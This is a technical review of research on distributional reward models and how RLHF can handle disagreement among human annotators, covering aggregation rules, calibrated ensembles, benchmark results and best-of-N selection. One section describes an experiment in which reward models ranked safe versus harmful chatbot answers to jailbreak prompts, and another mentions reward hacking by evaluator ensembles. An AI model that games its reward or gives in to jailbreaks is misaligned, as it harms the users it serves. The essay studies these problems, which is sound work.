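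This is a good reason to be cautious when only a few people have rated a response. But it justifies a penalty that shrinks as ratings accumulate, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the entropic penalty reflects risk aversion instead. If too few ratings are the problem, collecting more for divisive responses is a better solution. The argument is weaker for a reward model that has learned from thousands of similar responses, which may predict the mean accurately even when people are sharply divided.

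Agreement isn't proof of quality either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates the errors of a group of AI judges into a part they all share and a part specific to each judge. Averaging the scores reduces only the specific part, which is also the only part that disagreement reveals. If five judges have a shared error with a variance of 1 and specific errors with a variance of 0.1 each, the paper's formulas give a variance of 1.02 for the error in the average score. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the five scores, is only 0.08. If the judges instead share no error and their specific errors each have a variance of 1, the expected disagreement rises to 0.8, but the variance of the average's error falls to 0.2.

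They also prove that no method can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If all five judges overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if long answers were that much better. Human raters can share errors too, such as missing the same false claim in a fluent answer. Penalising disagreement would then favour the false answer over a true one they disagree about.

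### The case for the average

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that a single policy for everyone should maximise the average reward. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and assume that people's votes depend on the difference between two rewards, as in a Bradley-Terry model. Under mild conditions, a weighted sum plus a constant is the only way of combining the types' rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of reward functions that fits the votes.

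Comparisons don't fix a zero point for each type's rewards, which is a problem for rules other than averaging. Suppose type 1 values response A at 0 and B at 2, while type 2 values A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The lower of the two rewards is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so a worst-case rule selects B. Adding 10 to both of type 1's rewards changes nobody's votes, but the lower reward for A rises to 1.5 while B's stays at 0.5, so the rule now selects A. The average favours B by 0.5 in both cases.

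Shirali and colleagues note that their result rules out worst-case rules and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards. It also rules out applying the entropic score, low quantiles or standard deviation penalties across types whose rewards come only from comparisons. Those rules need ratings on a shared scale, or something like human anchor labels, so that zero means the same thing for each person. Even then, a pessimistic rule would give more influence to someone who habitually gives low ratings than to someone with the same opinions who gives high ones.

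The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each type should have. Shirali and colleagues consider equal weight for each person the natural choice, but they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more, and they call the decision social and political. Averaging also assumes that rewards are comparable between people. In a Bradley-Terry model, someone who votes inconsistently has smaller reward differences, so their preferences affect the average less even if they care just as much.

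One of their examples shows how far the average and the pessimistic rules can diverge. Three equally common types of user value summaries as follows:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The average favours short and long summaries equally. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, ranks medium summaries first because, like Bradley-Terry training, it follows the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and treat it as a failure. The worst-case rule and the entropic score at β = 1 also rank medium summaries first, by design. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the developer would rather please some users greatly or leave no user with a reward of 0.

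### Why the average needs annotator information

Maximising the average reward requires an accurate average, but not a prediction of the spread. Anonymous votes can't provide that accurate average. Earlier proofs of this covered particular models of how people vote, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model with at least two responses and two types of user.

Linking votes by the same person can show how much preferences vary between people, which anonymous votes can't. Suppose 60% of votes favour B over A. If everyone votes at random in that proportion, a person who votes twice will choose B both times 36% of the time. If instead 60% of people always choose B, two votes for B will occur 60% of the time. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict pairs of votes by the same person, estimate the variation from it, and use the result to correct DPO. In a small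 simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise over the option with the highest average reward, and the correction moved the policy towards that option.

If every type votes on every pair, the average reward can be recovered exactly using only the pairs on which all the types agree. In the summary example, all three types choose the long summary over the medium one in 6.9% of cases and the medium one in 2.5%, and the method discards the other 91%. The types can agree despite their different preferences because Bradley-Terry voters sometimes vote against their own preferences. The ratio of the two percentages is 2.72, or e, and its natural logarithm, 1, is the sum of the three types' reward differences (3 − 1 − 1). Dividing by three gives the difference between the two summaries' average rewards, 0.33.

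Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of annotator, any loss that depends on the responses only through the policy, and that is sure to find the best policy given enough data, must ignore every case of disagreement. Developers can avoid the problem and use all the data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this requires training and storing several models.

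They tested the unanimous-vote method by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the HH-RLHF dataset, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous votes matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous votes matched it on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The comparison favors the unanimous-vote method because the researchers drew new votes for each pair until all three user types agreed. Real annotators would have left many pairs without a usable label.

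### Ensembles that divide as annotators do

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several weighted reward functions, each intended to produce its own policy, instead of reducing the distribution to one score. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of reward functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 60% of annotators prefer A, reward functions with 60% of the weight should score A higher.

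A perfectly calibrated ensemble always exists, since it could contain one reward function for each annotator. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding one from vote shares is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact shares for every pair, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

An approximate ensemble can be much smaller. If it consists of the reward functions of k randomly chosen annotators, weighted equally, then on any pair the share of those annotators who prefer A differs from the population's share by a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k). An ensemble of 25 therefore has a mean squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, however large the population is. This proves that a small ensemble exists, but not that training will find it, because developers don't have the annotators' complete reward functions.

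A calibrated ensemble might include a reward function that reflects views almost nobody holds. Halpern and colleagues count a reward function as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with annotators exceeds m times that of the best single reward function, plus a small allowance. They prove that developers can remove these outliers while adding at most 1/(m − 1) to the typical error.

This guarantee helps little when people are deeply divided. In the version of MultiPref that Halpern and colleagues used, the majority held 63% of the votes on average, so even the best single reward function would disagree with at least 37% of votes. No reward function can disagree with more than 100% of votes, so m must be below 2.7 for any to count as an outlier. With m that low, the guarantee allows a typical error of at least 59 percentage points.

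To build an ensemble, they trained one reward model on the soft labels, trained the next on the remaining errors, and then readjusted all the weights. They repeated this until they had eight models based on Llama 3 8B for each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries. On all four, two to four models were enough to predict vote shares on new prompts better than any single deterministic reward function could.

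That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. A deterministic reward function always ranks one response higher, which amounts to predicting a 100–0 vote, so its squared error on a 60–40 split is at least 0.16. This limit doesn't apply to the probabilities of a Bradley-Terry model, which can predict 60% exactly. An ensemble of two equally weighted reward functions with opposite rankings predicts 50% for every pair, so its squared error on the same split is only 0.01. This useless ensemble beats the benchmark whenever the majority's average share is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The results for PersonalLLM (76%) and the Reddit summaries (84%) are therefore better evidence that the trained ensembles learned something about which pairs people disagree on.

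The reward models in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another. But the models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, since many different populations could produce the same vote shares, and Halpern and colleagues don't claim to recover the groups.

They suggest three ways to use the resulting policies. A system can show the user a response from each policy or a synthesis of those responses, let the user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight. Random choice preserves variety but can satisfy fewer people. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, always giving A satisfies 60% of them, while giving A 60% of the time and B 40% satisfies only 52% on average. Letting users choose could satisfy nearly everyone if the policies match what they want and they can tell which one to pick.

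## Tests of reward models on held-out annotations

The way to test a reward model that takes the least compute is to compare its outputs with annotations held out from training. Researchers don't have to train or run a language model, so they can try many designs on the same data. These tests can show whether a distributional model ranks responses more accurately, predicts votes better, or identifies which responses divide people, but not whether optimizing its rewards produces better text.

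### The measures

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model scores the preferred response higher. It doesn't depend on the size of the margin or the predicted spread, so a distributional model can gain accuracy only by predicting better averages. Disagreement also limits accuracy when each annotator's vote is scored separately, because even a model that always picks the majority's choice gets the minority's votes wrong. In the version of MultiPref that Halpern and colleagues used, the majority held 63% of the votes on average, so no model could match more than 63% of them.

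The Brier score and cross-entropy assess predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Cross-entropy is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. A model that always predicts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a cross-entropy of 0.693, and a model that is often confident and wrong does worse.

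On contested pairs, these scores barely separate good predictions from uninformative ones. If 60% of people prefer response A, a perfect prediction of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24 on a single vote, against 0.25 for an uninformative prediction of 0.5. Collecting several votes per pair reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Halpern and colleagues prove that squared error measured against the vote share of a few annotators equals, on average, the true error plus a constant. For a 60–40 population and four annotators, the constant is 0.06, so a perfect prediction scores 0.06 and a prediction that is 10 percentage points off scores 0.07. Because the constant is the same for every model, a large enough test can still rank the models.

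AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model detects contested pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher "contested" score than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

### Detecting contested pairs

If a scalar model captured disagreement, it would give contested pairs small margins. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models based on Llama 3 8B and about 500 held-out pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One scalar model, trained by regression on HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores, gave an average margin of 1.57 points when no annotator rejected the majority's choice and 0.86 when most annotators saw a tie. The average was 1.22 for diverging pairs and 1.34 for pairs with significant preferences on both sides, so the most sharply contested pairs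 got 85% of the margin of agreed pairs.

Training the regression model on every annotator's labels cut its margin from 1.57 to 0.68 for agreed pairs and from 0.86 to 0.34 for ties. Zhang and colleagues report that contested and agreed pairs still got similar margins.

They then tried to detect the pairs with significant preferences on both sides. For scalar models, they treated a small margin as a sign of such a pair. For Gaussian models, they used a low value of |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), choosing λ on a separate set of 500 pairs. For the five-way classifier, they multiplied the probabilities of the lowest and highest ratings.

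| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork, 27B (scalar) | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70B (scalar) | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, aggregated labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
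| Regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Gaussian, win-or-lose votes only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-Var (KL) | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Every distributional model did better than guessing, while every scalar model did slightly worse. The Mean-Var (KL) model was as accurate as the best Bradley-Terry model on both datasets, so its learned spread adds some information about disagreement without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't improve the ranking of responses.

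Even the best AUROC, 0.648, is modest. Suppose 120 of 1,000 pairs are contested, and the detection scores of contested and uncontested pairs follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags a fifth of the uncontested pairs then flags 38% of the contested ones. Of the 222 pairs flagged in total, 46 are contested, or about 21%, compared with 12% of all pairs. Detection this accurate could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is too unreliable for deciding how to treat any single response.

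The estimates are also imprecise, because each test sample has only about 55 to 75 such pairs. A standard approximation gives 95% margins of error of about ±0.07 for the classifier and ±0.08 for Mean-Var (KL) on MultiPref. The lead over Bradley-Terry models is probably real, but that over the Gaussian model trained only on wins and losses is less certain, especially on HelpSteer2, where it is 0.009.

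The comparison also put the scalar baselines at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues could reduce the influence of the margin in the Gaussian models by tuning λ, but they fixed the scalar rule in advance to treat small margins as the warning sign. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the opposite rule would work better. If large margins were the warning sign, Nemotron's 0.400 would become 0.600, almost equal to Mean-Var's 0.615. Large margins may work better because uncontested pairs include ties between similar responses, whereas people can hold strong opposing preferences only about responses that differ noticeably. Choosing the direction on the same development set would have been fairer, but it would not erase the advantage on HelpSteer2, where the best reversed scalar model would reach only 0.519.

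Zhang and colleagues also used the classifier to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They read the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive and found 21 where the responses differed over whether to comply or refuse, and eight that were underspecified. These are plausible causes of disagreement, but without a comparison sample of ordinary prompts it is hard to say how much the classifier helped to find such prompts.

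### Matching people's ratings

A model can correctly identify a response as divisive but mispredict how its ratings are distributed. Wang, He and colleagues therefore compared samples from the Diffusion Reward Model with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance, in rating points, that probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the observed one. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.804 for the Diffusion Reward Model and 1.030 for a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response. It was 1.032 both for a single bell curve fitted to the whole dataset and for a baseline that predicts one value per response.

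An error of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 is still large, although some of it comes from having few raters. If half of all people would rate a response 1 and half would rate it 3, the ratings of four random people would differ from the true distribution by 0.375 points on average.

The results for correctness are mixed. The diffusion model had a lower Wasserstein distance than the overall distribution (0.846 against 1.019), but a higher Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.251 against 0.224) and a slightly higher total absolute difference in probabilities (1.006 against 0.994). Of the three measures, only the Wasserstein distance takes into account how close the ratings are to each other. The diffusion model therefore seems to place correctness ratings in roughly the right part of the scale without accurately predicting how many people choose each one.

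Wang, He and colleagues didn't compare diffusion with a Gaussian or a five-way classifier that makes a separate prediction for each response. Their result shows that adapting the distribution to the response helps, but a much simpler model can also do that. It doesn't show that diffusion represents people's ratings better than those designs.

They also tested whether the model's samples form separate clusters when people disagree. Separate clusters formed for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The rate rises with disagreement, as it should, but it is already more than a third for responses that people largely agreed about. Used as a yes-or-no test for ratings at least two points apart, separate clusters would have an AUROC of 0.59. This is close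 to Zhang and colleagues' results, although their task concerned pairs of responses instead of single ones.

The spread may be more useful for showing when the model might be wrong. Wang, He and colleagues measured how much the sampled rewards of two responses overlap, then discarded the 30% of pairs with the most overlap. On the RMB benchmark, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. However, a scalar model can also be used to discard pairs, by dropping those whose rewards are closest, and they did not compare the two methods.

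Training can also improve a scalar model's predictions of vote shares. Padmakumar and colleagues asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and compared the averages with a small scalar model's probabilities. The model was off by an average of 16 percentage points on prompts with one correct answer and 26 on prompts with several. They then retrained it to leave a wider margin on pairs where Llama 3 70B gave the same answer all ten times, and a narrower one where its answers varied. The error fell to 23 points on prompts with several correct answers and hardly changed on the others.

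The test had only 150 pairs, and its targets were guesses about other people's preferences. Even so, the result suggests that better predictions of vote shares don't require a distributional model, since the retrained model still output one number per response. But that model had learned from a much larger model's judgments. The anchored Gaussian models had the same kind of help, which makes their results harder to interpret too.

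### Results on standard benchmarks

Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry, Gaussian and anchored Gaussian models on four datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. In RewardBench, one response in each pair is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other's code. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other benchmark, PPE. Its human preference data contain 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers (*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*). Each pair in either benchmark has one label, so neither can directly test whether a model predicts disagreement.

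The table gives RewardBench accuracy for eight of the ten combinations of base model and training data.

| Base model | Training data | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, hard labels | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1B | MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| 1B | HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
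| 1B | HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| 1B | PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| 3B | MultiPref | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 3B | HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| 8B | MultiPref | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| 8B | HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

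The plain Gaussian model is the best test of whether predicting a spread helps, because it learns from the same votes as the soft-label Bradley-Terry model. It was less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on three of the four datasets with the 1B base model, roughly equal at 3B, and ahead by 5.7 and 1.1 points at 8B. On PPE, the 8B Gaussian model was ahead by 0.5 points on one dataset and level on the other. Fang and colleagues note that Evan Frick's 2025 thesis also found Gaussian and Bradley-Terry models comparable. Larger models may make better use of the extra output, but two datasets are too few to establish that, and with only one figure per setting, the variation between training runs is unknown.

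That Gaussian model's near-parity is also a reason to doubt the 53.3% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for theirs. Both models use the same probit formula and differ mainly in how they treat ties, so the low accuracy may come from the training settings rather than the formula.

The anchored models did much better than the soft-label Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench, especially after training on MultiPref, but their gains on PPE were small and inconsistent. With the 3B base model and MultiPref, the model with Skywork anchors scored 82.1% on RewardBench, against 71.7% for soft-label Bradley-Terry. On PPE, the Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3%, while two of the three anchored models scored 58.2% and 56.3%. At 8B, the anchored models beat the soft-label Bradley-Terry model on PPE by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Sampling error on a benchmark of PPE's size is about 0.4 points per model.

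Fang and colleagues also report better calibration. With the 8B base model and MultiPref, Skywork anchors lowered the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.151 on RewardBench and from 0.234 to 0.228 on PPE. But after training on HelpSteer3, all six 1B models had Brier scores on PPE between 0.253 and 0.291, worse than always predicting 50%. They ranked 58% to 60% of the pairs correctly but were too confident. A developer could correct much of this overconfidence by dividing all the rewards by a constant chosen on held-out votes, which would not change the rankings. A comparison with Bradley-Terry models corrected in this way would show how much of the calibration gain depends on a learned spread.

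The Diffusion Reward Model's benchmark results are similarly hard to attribute to its distribution. It averaged 66.2 over six scores, against 62.3 for ArmoRM, a non-distributional model with the same training data and encoder, and 64.1 for a QRM model that uses a newer Llama model. Most of its lead over ArmoRM comes from RMB, where it scored 78.0 and ArmoRM scored 64.6. Without RMB, the averages are 63.9 for the diffusion model, 61.9 for ArmoRM and 64.7 for QRM. The diffusion model also depended on averaging many samples. On RewardBench v2, it scored 56.5% with one sample and 65.6% with 32, while ArmoRM scored 66.5% with its single output.

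### Did the anchors teach the model which responses are good?

Anchor labels fix the scale of a Gaussian model, but they also contain a stronger model's rating of each response. The Skywork model that supplied one set of labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above any model trained with its labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 86.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 81.7%. Fang and colleagues did not use these labels to train any of their Bradley-Terry models, so the comparison with the Gaussian models changes both the form of the reward and the information available in training.

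The results are partly consistent with copying. Averaged over the eight settings in the table, anchors from Skywork, the strongest source, raised the plain Gaussian's accuracy most, by 6.2 points, but anchors from DeepSeek-Flash, the weakest, added 4.6 points, more than the 3.4 from DeepSeek-Pro. Also consistent with copying, the gains were largest on MultiPref, where models trained only on votes did worst. With the 8B base model and HelpSteer2, where votes alone gave 88.2% accuracy, the three sets of anchors changed accuracy by −0.2, 0.6 and −0.6 points.

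Some models scored higher than the judge whose labels they were trained on, so copying the judge can't be the whole explanation. Models trained with DeepSeek-Flash anchors scored 83.8% with the 3B base model and HelpSteer3, and 83.1% with the 8B base model and MultiPref, while the judge scored 81.7%. On PPE the judge scored 57.6%, and the 8B models trained with its labels scored 61.0% and 61.3%. But votes and a judge's ratings have different errors, so a model that learns from both can outperform either, whether or not it predicts a spread. The 8B Bradley-Terry model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 87.1% on RewardBench without using the judge.

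Testing a scalar model with the same anchors would separate the two explanations. The model could keep its single output r and compute the probability that a response exceeds threshold τ as σ(r − τ), where σ is the logistic function. If it matched the anchored Gaussian, the extra supervision would account for the gains. Such a baseline is practical, since Fang and colleagues cite earlier work that trained Bradley-Terry models on a teacher's reward values or on attribute scores. They found that half of the anchor labels were enough to beat nearly all the baselines with the 1B base model, which shows that the labels are efficient but doesn't explain why they work.

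A test of the spread itself would compare the predicted vote shares with several people's votes on new pairs. Fang and colleagues held out part of each dataset, which would have suited this test, but they used it to choose which training checkpoint to keep.

Research on estimation uncertainty gives another reason to suspect that the added supervision contributed to Fang and colleagues' results. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian output layer, but not Gaussian models of disagreement, using base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Its main score rewards correct rankings in which the two responses' confidence intervals don't overlap, and penalises wrong ones. No method was best in every test, and the size and starting point of the base model mattered most. Methods that keep the base model frozen improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model, already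 trained on about 26 million preference pairs, instead of a general-purpose language model. Fang and colleagues started from general-purpose Llama models, so Skywork's anchor labels may have supplied some of the knowledge they would have gained from a better starting point.

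## Best-of-N selection experiments

In a selection experiment, researchers use several reward models or scoring rules to select from the same responses, then evaluate the selections against a separate standard of quality. Because the responses are the same, any difference in the results comes from the scoring. The standard can be a set of labels, a stronger reward model or a panel of people, but only a panel can show directly whether a selection serves people who disagree.

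### Choosing between a safe and a harmful response

The simplest best-of-N experiment has N = 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran one in 2023 using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving help that it should refuse. They selected prompts that ChatGPT and Claude had both answered, one safely and the other harmfully, which gave them 187 pairs of responses. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how accurate each model was on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness.

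| Training labels | Reward model | Score used | Harmful response ranked first | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | Scalar | Single output | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Scalar | Single output | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Scalar | Single output | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Gaussian | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Gaussian | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
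| Both | Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The first two rows show how helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The model trained only on helpfulness ranked a harmful response first about half the time, because harmful responses usually do what the user asked. The model trained only on harmlessness rarely ranked one first, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

When responses were scored by mean reward, both distributional models ranked the harmful response first more often than the scalar model did. They improved on the scalar model only when the score was the 1% quantile, which for a Gaussian is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. For example, on a prompt requesting an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, the Gaussian model gave the harmful response a higher mean than the safe one but also a larger spread, and so a lower 1%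 quantile. The improvement therefore came from scoring by the quantile, which requires a learned spread that a scalar model lacks.

The percentages correspond to 47 harmful choices for the scalar model, 38 for the Gaussian quantile and 25 for the categorical quantile. The Gaussian's nine fewer harmful choices than the scalar model may be due to chance, which is a less likely explanation for the categorical model's 22 fewer. However, the categorical model has only ten reward levels, so many pairs may have tied at the 1% quantile unless the calculation interpolated between levels. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't describe how they handled ties.

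The safe response is always the right choice in this test, so a rule that always favoured refusals would get a perfect score. The helpfulness comparisons check for this, but mostly on harmless requests. Borderline requests, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous drug dose, would better show whether selecting by the quantile also rejects useful answers.

The disagreement was also between two labelling goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than people with different preferences. A developer who knows which goal each label served can train a separate reward model for each goal and combine their scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the distributional approach when nobody recorded the goal.

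### A gold reward model as the judge

Fang and colleagues used a larger pool of candidates and the gold-model design that Gao and colleagues introduced. Llama 3.2 1B generated responses to 500 held-out prompts from the Unified-Feedback dataset. Proxy reward models with 3 billion parameters, trained on MultiPref, each chose one response per prompt. UltraRM-13b, a 13-billion-parameter scalar reward model, then scored the chosen responses, and the researchers averaged its scores over the prompts.

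All three anchored Gaussian models beat the other models, and the one with Skywork anchors did best. The two Bradley-Terry models, trained on soft and hard labels, performed about as well as the plain Gaussian model, so learning a spread from votes alone did not noticeably improve selection.

The anchored models were also trained on stronger models' ratings, which could explain their lead even if the spread did not help. Two of the three anchored models with this base model and training data predicted PPE's human votes less accurately than the soft-label Bradley-Terry model did, yet UltraRM scored the anchored models' choices higher. The anchors may have brought these models closer to other AI judges' standards than to people's preferences.

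Fang and colleagues also selected responses using different quantiles of an anchored model's predicted distribution. Lower quantiles, which subtract more of the spread from the mean, gave higher gold scores. They conclude that penalising uncertainty makes selection more reliable.

This result is better evidence for penalising error than for penalising disagreement. In the earlier example, eight people rate the polarising response 1 and two rate it −2, while all ten rate the bland response 0.3. A perfect scalar gold model would score the responses at their means, 0.4 and 0.3, so if a low quantile selected the bland one to protect the unhappy minority, the gold score would fall by 0.1. Since the gold scores rose, the spread probably identified responses that the proxy had overrated by UltraRM's standard. That could help against overoptimization, but a scalar judge can't show whether a choice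 serves divided users better.

For the penalty to improve the ranking, the spread must also contain information that the mean lacks. A quantile score has the form μ + zσ, where z is fixed and is negative for quantiles below the median. If the spread were an exact linear function of the mean, σ = a + bμ, the score would be (1 + zb)μ + za. This would rank responses exactly as the mean does if 1 + zb is positive, and in reverse if it is negative. Mean and spread were more strongly correlated in the plain Gaussian model than in the anchored ones, but Fang and colleagues report the quantile comparison only for the anchored version. It is therefore unclear whether a Gaussian model trained on votes alone would benefit from the same rule.

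### Questions with a right answer

Wang, He and colleagues tested a milder penalty on the Diffusion Reward Model. They ranked candidates by the average of their sampled rewards minus 0.4 standard deviations, instead of by the average alone. They evaluated this on PPE Correctness, which covers science, mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and on RMB, in which the model had to pick the labelled best response from two or three candidates.

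| Test | Candidates | Accuracy using the mean | Change with the penalty, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPE Correctness | 2 | 51.2% | +0.06 |
| PPE Correctness | 4 | 54.3% | +0.12 |
| PPE Correctness | 8 | 56.2% | +0.17 |
| PPE Correctness | 16 | 57.4% | +0.18 |
| PPE Correctness | 32 | 57.6% | +0.16 |
| RMB harmlessness | 2 | 74.5% | +0.24 |
| RMB harmlessness | 3 | 62.5% | +0.30 |
| RMB helpfulness | 2 | 80.0% | +0.28 |
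| RMB helpfulness | 3 | 68.2% | +0.38 |

The penalty helped in all nine settings, but only slightly. A gain of 0.16 points is one extra correct choice in 625 questions. However, the penalty takes almost no extra compute once the model has sampled its rewards, while generating 32 candidates instead of 16 added only 0.26 points for twice as many responses.

These gains also provide little evidence about disagreement between people, because PPE Correctness uses questions with checkable answers and RMB provides a single label for the best response. The spread can help on such tests only by showing where the average reward is unreliable.

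Wang, He and colleagues also allowed abstention. They used the sampled rewards to estimate the probability that the second-ranked response was better than the top-ranked one, then discarded the 30% of cases where it was highest. In the table below, the accuracy on discarded cases can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Test | All cases | Retained 70% | Discarded 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
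| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 44.7% | 48.3% | 36% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 50.8% | 57.0% | 36% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 60.9% | 62.9% | 56% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 62.9% | 64.3% | 60% |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 69.4% | 70.4% | 67% |
| RMB helpfulness | 65.7% | 72.2% | 51% |
| RMB harmlessness | 61.2% | 68.2% | 45% |

The estimate identified unreliable choices well in mathematics and on RMB, but hardly at all in programming. Abstaining raised accuracy much more than the penalty did, but the two gains aren't comparable, because abstaining removes hard cases without improving any choice. On RMB helpfulness, the model made about 66 correct choices per 100 cases without abstaining, and about 51 in the 70 cases it kept when it abstained on the other 30. Abstaining is useful only if the developer has a better way to handle the removed cases, such as asking the user what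 they meant or sending the case to a person. As in their pairwise tests, Wang, He and colleagues did not compare their model with a scalar model that abstains on close scores.

One experiment on PPE Correctness compared several reward models, using each model's average reward to select among candidates. Results for both versions of the diffusion model kept improving as the number of candidates grew and were the best overall, while results for some of the other models levelled off or declined. This suggests that the diffusion model's averages are more robust to selection, but it doesn't show that the predicted spread is responsible.

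### Ratings from a panel of people

Zou and colleagues compared selection rules by having five people rate each response from 0 to 10 without knowing which rule had chosen it. The results cover 500 prompts, which they say came from MT-Bench, although the standard version of that benchmark has only 80 questions.

The table gives the average rating and, in brackets, the average standard deviation among the five raters.

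| Selection rule | All prompts | Most contested fifth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest average reward | 7.56 (0.67) | 7.62 (1.00) |
| Penalty for unusual responses | 7.82 (0.61) | 7.81 (0.85) |
| Entropic score | 7.84 (0.60) | 8.18 (0.74) |
| Entropic score with a cap on the risk premium | 7.83 (0.58) | 8.11 (0.65) |
| Smallest spread among responses with near-best entropic scores | 8.08 (0.55) | 8.34 (0.65) |
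| Highest average reward, after noise-robust fine-tuning | 8.17 (0.69) | 8.25 (0.91) |

The tie-breaking rule in the fifth row did best among the rules applied to the original language model. Its advantage over ordinary best-of-N was larger when raters disagreed more about the response ordinary best-of-N chose. When the prompts are split into fifths by this disagreement, from least to most, the gains were 0.13, 0.24, 0.45, 0.76 and 1.04 points. The two rules tied on 80 of the 100 prompts in the fifth with the least disagreement. In the fifth with the most, the tie-breaking rule won on 51 prompts, tied on 45 and lost on four.

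Two comparisons make the case for a disagreement penalty less clear. Across all prompts, the entropic score was only 0.02 points better than the penalty for unusual responses, which relies on a classifier trained to recognise mismatched or damaged text and doesn't use disagreement. The language model in the last row, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the assumption that 10% of preference labels were wrong, received the highest overall rating. Applying the tie-breaking rule to this model reduced the raters' standard deviation from 0.69 to 0.58 but left the average rating almost unchanged, at 8.15.

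### What the risk measure detected

According to the experiment's description, one group of raters scored responses for selection and a separate group judged the selected responses. However, an appendix lists the same 8.08 result under a version of the selection rule that measures risk with paraphrases. The result therefore seems to come from using paraphrases to select responses, with people judging only the final choices.

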